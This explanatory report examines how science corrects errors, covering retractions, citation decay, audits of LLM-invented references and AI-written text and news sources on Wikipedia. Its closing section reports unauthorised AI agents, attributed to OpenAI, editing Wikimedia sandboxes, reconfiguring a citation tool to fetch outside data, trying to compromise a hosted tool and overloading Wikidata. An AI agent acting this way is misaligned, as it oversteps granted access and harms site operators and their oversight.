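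If evaluators are unbiased, Friedman is right, and the better paradigm always wins in the end, but a modest bias can change the outcome. Suppose that evaluators accept 60% of better-paradigm candidates if they share that paradigm and 40% if they don't, and that the figures for worse-paradigm candidates are 54% and 36%. Both sides are equally biased, and better-paradigm candidates do slightly better than their rivals both with evaluators who share their paradigm (60% against 54%) and with those who don't (40% against 36%). But if most evaluators hold the worse paradigm, most of its candidates are judged by someone who shares their paradigm, while most better-paradigm candidates are not. In the model, the better paradigm dies out if fewer than about 37% of senior scientists hold it at the start.

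This trap exists only if evidence discriminates poorly between the two sides. Akerlof and Michaillat measure that by a field's power, the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a worse-paradigm candidate. The better paradigm wins from any starting point if

power ≥ α + ε ÷ (1 + ε)

where α is now the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a better-paradigm candidate and ε is the strength of the bias. In the example α is 50% and ε is 20%, so power would have to reach 67%, but it is only 55%.

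Their historical cases suggest two ways for power to be low. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. Few astronomers accepted that the Earth moves around the Sun until Galileo's telescope made the older theory hard to defend. In other cases the evidence exists but has little influence on who gets promoted. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients whose doctors bled them early were 76% more likely to die than those bled later, yet a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. American surgeons went on removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it for breast cancer long after a 1961 comparison found that patients survived just as often after less drastic operations, and in 1968 that operation still made up 86% of breast-cancer surgery.

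Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't show how often such traps occur. The model assumes that scientists keep one paradigm for their whole career. If some switched when the evidence changed, false paradigms would be less likely to persist.

### How long retractions take

The best-measured form of correction is retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) counts 62,735 retracted papers in the October 2026 copy of the Retraction Watch database. Of these, 13,210 were retracted in 2023, more than in any other year. Many of that year's retractions involved paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. The number has since fallen. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, which uses a different database, counts 6,844 retraction notices in 2025,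 18.5% fewer than in 2024, though mass retractions had inflated the 2024 figure and some recent notices may not have reached the databases yet.

Retraction is still rare. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found rates from about 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi, whose journals retracted papers in bulk. A high rate may mean that a publisher published more bad papers or that it did more to remove them, so we can't infer from these rates how many bad papers remain.

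The delay before retraction varies just as widely. Across 46,087 retractions, Oppenlaender found that the median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE to 1,568 days (more than four years) at PLoS. IEEE, an engineering society, has withdrawn thousands of conference abstracts in bulk. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) gives a mean of about two and a half years for 15,461 articles. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) reports a median of two years in biomedicine but a mean of 3.9, because some retractions took decades. None of these figures include papers that should have been retracted but haven't been.

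### What happens to citations afterwards

Citations to most papers eventually decline, so a fall after retraction proves little without a comparison. Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journal and year. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. The ratio fell to 0.66 one year after the year of retraction and to 0.47 two years after. Kühberger and colleagues found much the same with over 3,000 papers. Yearly citations to retracted papers fell from 4.85 to 1.93, while those to comparable papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73. So retraction reduces the copying of an error by roughly half or a little more, but doesn't stop it.

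*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 30% of the cited papers in its sample had more citations after retraction than before, and concluded that retraction was not associated with a fall in citations. But a paper retracted within a year of publication has had little time to collect citations, so it can easily gain more afterwards even if retraction deters most authors from citing it. The matched comparisons are better evidence of whether retraction reduces citations.

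Authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some authors may have finished writing before the notice appeared, but journals typically take months, not years, to publish a manuscript, so this delay can't explain most of the missing acknowledgments.

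Notorious papers are an exception. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism received 867 citations in the 12 years after its full retraction in 2010, compared with 642 in the 12 years before, but many of the later authors were warning readers about it. A study that Hsiao and Schneider cited found that 72% of citations from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction.

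*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) offers an explanation based on a model that treats a false finding like an infection. People catch it from colleagues, and news of the retraction cures them. But people pass on that news mainly to those who already know the finding, since nobody else has a reason to care. The model therefore predicts that retraction works better for well-known findings. In a comparison of 5,256 retracted papers with matched papers, those cited more before retraction lost more citations afterward, both in number and, less clearly, as a percentage.

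The same model also predicts, more surprisingly, that a delayed retraction is more effective because more people have heard of the finding by then. But in data from Kühberger and colleagues, papers retracted within two years of publication went on to receive 70% fewer citations than their matches, while those retracted later received 52% fewer. The two groups may differ in other respects, but the data show no sign that waiting helps.

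Delay may also explain a case in which correction had almost no effect. In 2019, four researchers reported 172 clinical-trial papers by the nutrition scientist Zatollah Asemi to the journals. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, the notices that followed came an average of five years after publication, and 70 papers received none. Citations to the papers followed much the same pattern with or without a notice. The researchers think the trials had already become embedded in the literature. Only 23 of the papers were retracted, so the result is stronger evidence about milder warnings than about retractions.

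Correcting a paper doesn't correct the works that relied on it. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) describes 88 articles flagged for citing retracted work. Authors replied about 44 of them and took corrective action on 11. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that Wikipedia editors took a median of 228 days to fix a citation to a retracted paper in the physical sciences, but 2,720 days, or more than seven years, in the life sciences. Notifying authors doesn't reliably help either. In a randomised trial presented at the Peer Review Congress, nearly 250,000 emails to authors about retracted papers had no significant effect on later citations.

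### Does science correct itself?

Those who think the scientific literature corrects itself can point out that the errors that matter most meet the most resistance. Retraction reduces citations, especially to well-known papers, and Hsiao and Schneider found that authors eventually stop citing old retracted papers. A false claim that a field accepts will also begin to conflict with other findings. Nissen and colleagues argue that researchers then have a strong reason to re-examine it, because a paper that resolves the conflict is more than another negative result. On this view, the many weak papers in the literature don't matter much as long as the claims that people build on get tested.

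Sceptics reply that the pressures producing errors are stronger than those removing them. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that small studies, flexible analysis and a preference for striking results would make most published findings in many fields false. He calculated this from assumptions rather than by counting false findings. Later evidence suggests that criticism alone changes little. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) gathered 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small, real effect, and this did not improve despite five decades of criticism. The paper's explanation is that laboratories with quick, unreliable methods publish more and so spread their methods. In its model, repeating other people's experiments slows the decline but doesn't stop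 it.

An error can persist even after a direct refutation. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles citing one of three papers that exposed a scientific myth; 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it. Three myths are a small sample, and researchers may have picked them for debunking because they were unusually persistent. But Kühberger and colleagues note that failed replications in general seem to affect citations much less than retractions do, if at all. Since retractions are rare, most errors have to die out through this weaker form of correction.

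The two sides could both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. The evidence for self-correction is strongest for prominent claims over long periods, while the evidence against it is strongest for the ordinary literature over years or decades. A correction that takes forty years is little help to a reader who needs a reliable answer now. The two sides disagree more directly about whether people have an incentive to find errors. Better checking tools should speed up correction if people do, but may go unused otherwise. Invented references are a good test, because software can find them easily, yet publishers have so far done little about the papers that contain them.

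## How many invented references has AI added to the scientific literature?

The largest audit so far estimates that LLMs added about 147,000 invented references to four collections of papers in 2025. Another audit looked at one of those collections, the biomedical archive PubMed Central, and confirmed only 4,046 in just over three years. Both figures could be roughly right, because the audits counted different things.

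### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The peer-reviewed papers were a random tenth of the biomedical articles in PubMed Central.

They looked up each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large bibliographic databases, and accepted close matches as well as exact ones. This left 4.9% unmatched. Many of these were websites, news articles or titles that the software had extracted incorrectly, so they had an LLM discard anything that didn't look like an academic reference, then extracted the remaining titles again. This lowered the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar reduced it further.

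A reference that fails all these checks may still be real, for example if it cites a small journal that no database covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't try to judge individual references. They measured how the unmatched share changed over time. It was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024. Their regression model is more elaborate, but the idea is a subtraction:

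hallucinated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

If 1% of references failed to match before LLMs and 1.4% fail now, about 0.4% are probably hallucinated, though nobody can say which ones. The estimates for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
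| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that the trend through August continued through December. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplies nearly two-thirds of the August total. The sample from that archive contains only about 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is fewer than 800, so the figure of 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive. A small error in the PubMed Central rate would noticeably change the 2025 total.

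The method assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. If authors began to cite more works that databases miss, the excess would include those. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the share rose in all four collections, which cover different fields and had their references extracted in different ways. The excess was also larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs. The estimate could also be too low, because a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as a match.

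Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth, grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. The authors responsible tended to be inexperienced. On arXiv, these papers' last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 they had largely caught up in yearly output, so the people most likely to add invented references are now writing many more papers than before.

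### How many get past moderators and journals

Moderators at arXiv filter out some hallucinated references without looking for them. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts they rejected were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past moderation.

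They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some of these may be real works that are missing from the databases, and an editor would have no reason to remove those. Prestigious journals offered only limited protection. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but among the rest they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

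Publishers seem to do better than the 85.3% suggests, because that figure excludes manuscripts they rejected. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Journals may well be rejecting many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correcting the reference lists of those they accept.

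The references that get through also add more entries for nonexistent works to Google Scholar. These entries make later checks less reliable, and references to them have risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

### Why an audit of the same archive found far fewer

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked references in 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They began with references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the medical index PubMed gives each article. They compared each cited title with the title that PubMed or the publishers' registry Crossref lists under that number. Software and an LLM filtered out mismatches caused by formatting. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles in four databases, and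 counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them contained it.

An audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one paper in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277.

These rates are far below those of Zhao and colleagues. In the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly one reference in 7,700 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 20 times as high.

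The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains most of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The audit excluded the 28.5 million references without one, 23% of the total. Topaz and colleagues describe these as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index, but invented references would normally be among them too. The two audits would agree if a little over 1% of the excluded references were invented, which seems plausible, though neither audit tested it.

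The standard of proof also differed. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries from the *Lancet* audit and found that its classification was right 91% of the time, but nobody measured how many invented references it missed. The audit also excluded garbled references to real papers, such as one that listed *Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID* for an article with a much longer title. A badly garbled title matches nothing, so Zhao and colleagues' excess of 146,932 may include some references to real papers if LLMs garble titles more often than people used to.

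The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum for one kind of invented reference, and the excess as a rough estimate of the total. Editors correcting papers need individually identified cases, which a statistical excess can't provide. The *Lancet* audit is also good evidence of the trend, because it applied the same exclusions every year.

A third estimate falls between the two. Naddaf and Quill had Grounded AI's software scan about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65, or 1.6% of the sample, cited something that didn't seem to exist. That is about seven times the *Lancet* audit's figure for that year, and it is probably too low, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. If the same 1.6% rate held for all scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would contain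 an invalid reference.

Some audits have instead greatly overcounted invented references. An early version of İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of LLM research could not be traced. When İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files, he found that none of the 939 suspect references were fabricated. The original software had misread identifiers and missed all the references in 16 papers. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers. Zhao and colleagues' baseline would cancel out such errors if they stayed constant over time, but a simple count of unmatched references would include them.

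### What audits of computer science conferences found

Several teams have looked more closely at conference papers, which make up much of the published work in computer science. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) studied 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. It concentrated on references to papers in the field's own archive or on arXiv, both of which fully list their contents. Software flagged 2,950 papers, and a manual check found that 295 of them cited work that doesn't exist. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of that year. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL found such references in more than 100 accepted papers when it checked the final versions of its 2026 papers.

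The count depends heavily on the definition, as two audits of NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, show. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations across 51 of them, about 1% of the papers. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly 5% of papers. Their count also included real titles with substantially wrong author lists, and likely cases as well as confirmed ones.

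GhostCite, a study by Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), covers a longer period. Their software checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing these and judged 739 to be invalid. An average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference in 2020–2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Most of the earlier period came before LLMs were in wide use, so people or faulty software probably produced some of the invalid references. The increase is therefore a better measure of AI's effect than the total.

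Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses, in which 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, but the answers fit the older evidence that authors copy references without consulting the source, which comes from misprints repeated across papers.

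In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. One of these references gave the title and conference of a real paper but attributed it to well-known researchers who had not written it. A check that compares only titles, like Zhao and colleagues', would miss it.

### Papers by authors who don't exist

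LLMs can also invent a paper's author. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that models asked to make up experts kept producing the same names. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its responses, often paired with "Marcus Chen" when asked for two people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. OpenAI's models used "Elara Voss" most often, though less consistently.

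They then searched academic databases for these names. Several appeared as authors on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and one paper listed both Vasquez and Thorne, though different companies' models tend to produce the two names. Some of these names belong to real people, so Brzozowski and Chung checked whether anyone with the name worked in the stated field at the stated institution, and found nobody.

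The largest batch was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI there. A search for two journals that don't exist returned 1,655 papers. Their stated publication dates were between 2020 and 2023, but the registry's timestamps show that nearly all of their DOIs dated from March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search hadn't used her name.

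These papers undermine reference checks in a new way. If someone cites one, the DOI works and the title matches, so a program that tests only whether a reference exists will accept it. The false dates and the pace of the uploads, about 25 a day for two months, point to deliberate, automated fraud rather than careless use of a chatbot. The extent of the damage is unclear, because the study doesn't show that genuine papers cite them. None of the 35 papers on one suspicious ResearchGate profile had been cited. The names are becoming less useful for detection, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, chose Elena Vasquez only 6% of the time.

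### How often do recent models invent references?

Models that answer from memory still often invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asking models to supply it without searching the web. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that doesn't exist. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% did, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

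The test was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was one the team had earlier identified as fabricated, and the prompt demanded full bibliographic details. The responses rarely resembled the published fabrications, so the LLMs were mostly making up new references rather than repeating old ones. In the model of a growing record, LLMs so far seem to add new errors more than they copy existing ones.

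Newer models don't always cite more reliably. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and could not verify 11.4% to 56.8% of their references, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (11.4% against 45.3%), but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (56.8% against 48.8%). All ten were less reliable when asked for recent work than for classic papers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination, since a recent paper has had less time to be mentioned in the training corpus.

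AI systems invent far fewer references when they can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems with web access, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and found that they invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. An address counted as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive had never saved a copy. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, found that only 1–2% were invented. Specialised academic tools may do better still. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, and found none invented. Such tools retrieve real papers first and can then use ordinary code to check that each citation in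 the answer matches one of them.

The published rate kept rising even though models with search invent so few references, partly because of publication delays. Biomedical journals typically take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers from early 2026 reflect the tools that authors used in 2025. Many authors may also use older or free models, or ask for references without turning on search. The *Lancet* audit's rate rose much more slowly between the end of 2025 and early 2026 than before, from 51.3 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers, but seven weeks of data are too few to tell whether it is levelling off.

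### Could something other than AI explain the rise?

Neither large audit can prove that an LLM produced any particular reference, and paper mills are the main alternative explanation. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one suspicious pattern from the *Lancet* audit: 11 papers in a single surgical journal shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The audit's team also mentions changes in journal indexing as a possible contributor.

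Paper mills alone don't fit the evidence well. A mill would probably produce many papers full of invented references, but 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two. Mills can also use LLMs, so an invented reference from a mill may still come from AI. Even if AI caused none of the fabricated references in 2023, when the rate was about four per 10,000 papers, that rate would account for less than 10% of the rate in early 2026. Widespread use of LLMs is the obvious candidate to explain the rest, and it would also explain the link with AI-assisted writing that Zhao and colleagues found.

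An author whose paper contains an invented reference may not have used an LLM. Sakai and colleagues point out that such a reference can come from Google Scholar, a reference manager or another paper's reference list, so they argue against punishing authors automatically. However, arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for clear evidence of unchecked AI output.

### How much harm does an invented reference do?

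A sentence can be true even if its reference is invented. Authors often add references to statements that specialists already accept, and the dental paper's conclusions still stood after it was corrected. Invented references do more damage when the references are the evidence, as in a review article. Reviews in the *Lancet* audit had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. In a 2025 review of surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented.

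Invented references are also rare compared with older kinds of citation error. Before LLMs, about 8% of references in medical articles seriously misrepresented their source. At Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, a biomedical reader in August 2025 would have met about thirty of these for every invented reference. Even tripling the number of invented references would add less than a tenth to the total of seriously wrong references.

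An invented reference may matter more as a warning about the rest of the paper. Nobody successfully looked up that source, and authors who accepted one reference from a chatbot probably accepted others. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that hallucinated references are more often a sign of broader problems with a paper than an isolated slip.

The larger unknown is how often AI leads authors to cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. No audit as large as those of invented references has measured this, and the available evidence comes from chatbots' answers rather than published papers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that at least 15–20% of the claims in chatbots' answers had no support in any page the chatbot had cited or retrieved, and these claims scored lower for accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified*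 (2026) tested AI systems that write long research reports. As the systems searched more, their claims reflected the cited sources less accurately, but their links worked and looked relevant just as often.

Search may therefore replace some invented references with real ones that don't support the claim. Audits that check only whether a work exists would show an improvement, but readers who relied on the claim would be no better off.

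## What is AI-generated text doing to Wikipedia?

AI-generated text is weakening the link between Wikipedia's articles and the sources they cite. Some editors paste in chatbot text whose references are real but don't contain the claims they are cited for, and others cite AI-written news sites. Wikipedia's volunteers have responded with increasingly strict rules, but there is little evidence yet of how well the rules work.

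### Why Wikipedia depends on outside sources

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, usually without giving a real name, so readers can't judge an article by its author's credentials. To make up for this, Wikipedia's verifiability rule asks editors to cite published sources that readers can check. A companion rule forbids original research, meaning facts and arguments that no source has published. If a statement has no source, another editor can tag it "citation needed" or remove it. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), written with the French news outlet Next for the association Wikimédia France, explains that Wikipedia summarises independent sources and produces no information of its own. An editor who follows the verifiability rule can therefore still add something false if the source is wrong.

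In circular sourcing, an outside publication copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia, and an editor then cites that publication as the claim's source. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He had invented the name as a private joke and gave no source. Websites, newspapers and a book from a university press repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited one of the newspapers. The name stayed in the article until 2014, when Eric Randall exposed the joke in The New Yorker and editors removed it.

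Once the newspaper had printed the name, the Wikipedia article seemed to satisfy the verifiability rule, because the reference was real and supported the claim. To spot the problem, an editor would have had to notice that the name appeared in Wikipedia before it appeared in the newspaper. LLMs could make this kind of circular sourcing more common, because they are trained on Wikipedia and can repeat its errors on any number of websites without citing it.

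### How many new articles does AI write?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two AI detectors on recently created pages. These programs score how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, and the user chooses how high a score must be for the text to be flagged. Brooks and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. People almost certainly wrote those articles, so the flagged ones were false alarms. At the same thresholds, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones.

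The flagged share isn't quite the share that AI wrote, because detectors make mistakes in both directions:

flagged share = (AI share × share of AI text caught) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

The detector flagged 5% of the articles and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. AI therefore wrote about 4% of the articles if the detector catches all AI text, and about 8% if it catches only half. In either case, people would have written nearly a fifth of the flagged articles. Brooks and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds. They also found that flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their author or took one side of a controversy, so editors may have had reasons to delete many of them regardless of who wrote them.

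Wiki Education runs programmes, many of them in university courses, that bring in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in 2025 the organisation ran the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them (5.8%). None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the flagged share rose every term after that, so the 5.8% average understates recent use.

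Researchers at Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education later ran Pangram on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without supplying the dates. It classed all of them as human. This is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags human prose on Wikipedia, but the test didn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

### Real sources that don't support the text

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in summer 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles by hand. Only 7% of the articles cited sources that don't exist, fewer than the staff had expected. Usually, the problem was a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, and in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

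Roughly ten articles failed verification for every one that had an invented source. If scholarly papers written with AI resemble these articles, the large audits of invented references are measuring the smaller problem. But researchers who know their field may do better than students who are new to both the subject and Wikipedia.

Wiki Education gives no failure rate for articles that Pangram didn't flag, and people also cite sources that don't support their claims. In medical journals, about 8% of references seriously misrepresent their source. But a person would very rarely write an article in which nearly every cited sentence lacks support, so AI probably accounts for most of the failures.

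A sentence that fails verification may still be true. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, told a panel in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match each claim with a source that contains it (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he had found some failure of this kind in every flagged text he had checked. These are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem.

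When a citation in AI-generated text doesn't support the sentence it's attached to, the likely cause is the order in which the chatbot worked. Someone who follows Wikipedia's rule reads a source and then writes down what it contains. A chatbot that answers from memory writes the sentence without a source and then adds a reference that suits the topic. If the editor pastes in the result without reading the source, nobody has checked whether it supports the sentence.

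Other editors find AI-generated text hard to catch. They used to judge newcomers partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject, and Ross says AI text makes those signals less reliable. Most of the edits Wiki Education reverted had looked acceptable on a quick review. Its staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the participants had probably spent creating them. The staff moved recent work back to practice pages, cut some articles to a few lines and proposed others for deletion, though other editors cancelled several of those proposals.

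AI text that stays up can also spread within Wikipedia. A handful of participants set off the detector because they had started their drafts with AI-written passages from existing Wikipedia articles.

### Translations that change the text or its sources

Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and editors often translate articles from one to another. A translation normally reuses the original's references, so readers depend on the translator to keep each claim with the source that supports it. An LLM can break that connection by adding a sentence, dropping a qualification or replacing one reference with another. The result still looks fully sourced, and readers who don't know the original language can't easily compare the two versions.

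404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how OKA, a group that organises AI translations of Wikipedia articles, responded to criticism. Its translators must now give each finished draft to a second LLM to check against the original for discrepancies, omissions and inaccuracies. OKA's representative, Zimmerman, said initial findings suggested the check was highly effective, and that the group might introduce formal peer review if it wasn't enough. 404 Media was sceptical, and pointed to a private school that used AI to check AI-generated questions and found a failure rate of at least 10% in internal tests.

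Comparing two texts is probably easier for an LLM than translating without mistakes, so the second check may well catch many errors. But it only tests whether the translation matches the original. If the original cites a source that doesn't support its claim, an accurate translation repeats the mistake in another language.

### News sites written by AI

A Wikipedia editor who carefully reads every source can still add AI-generated errors if AI wrote the source. The news outlet Next has spent years tracking French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. Truong says these sites copy the look and vocabulary of the press to attract visitors, earn advertising money or run influence campaigns.

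Next's list has grown from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Part of the growth may come from a wider search, since readers have sent in more than 5,000 reports through Next's browser extension. But the sites' audience has grown too, with the share of the French population visiting the 250 most popular ones rising from 25% in October 2025 to almost 40% in April 2026. Search companies have helped the sites find readers. When the list had 8,900 sites, Next (2025) found that 251 of them had been among the top 1,000 recommended by Google's Discover feed.

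Wikipedia's editors have cited many of these sites. In 2025 Next gave them a list of just over 800 that were cited in the encyclopedia, and the editors found no false positives when they checked it. A much larger count followed in November 2026, when Next and Wikimédia France announced a partnership. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-information service, reports that Wikipedia had traced more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of the sites, or about 14 per site. Those 2,187 sites make up more than a tenth of Next's full list.

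The count doesn't show how many of the claims are false. An AI-generated site may have rewritten an accurate newspaper report, in which case the Wikipedia article is correct but cites the wrong publication. But Next and Wikimédia France say that probably nobody has reviewed what these sites publish, so a reference to one gives readers little reason to believe the claim. The usual checks on a reference don't catch the problem, because the page exists and may well contain the claim. An editor has to find out how the page was produced.

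Volunteers are cleaning up references to 31 of the sites in December 2026, one a day. At that pace, all 2,187 would take about six years, though it could go faster if a few sites account for most of the references. The partners also want to block such sources before editors can add them, which matters more in the long run because Next receives dozens of new reports every week.

### Edits by OpenAI's agents

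AI systems can also edit Wikipedia's sites directly. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported unauthorised activity by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It believes OpenAI operated them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks these were attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these agents.

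The agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, a shared database of facts. The foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. It found no evidence that its systems or data had been compromised.

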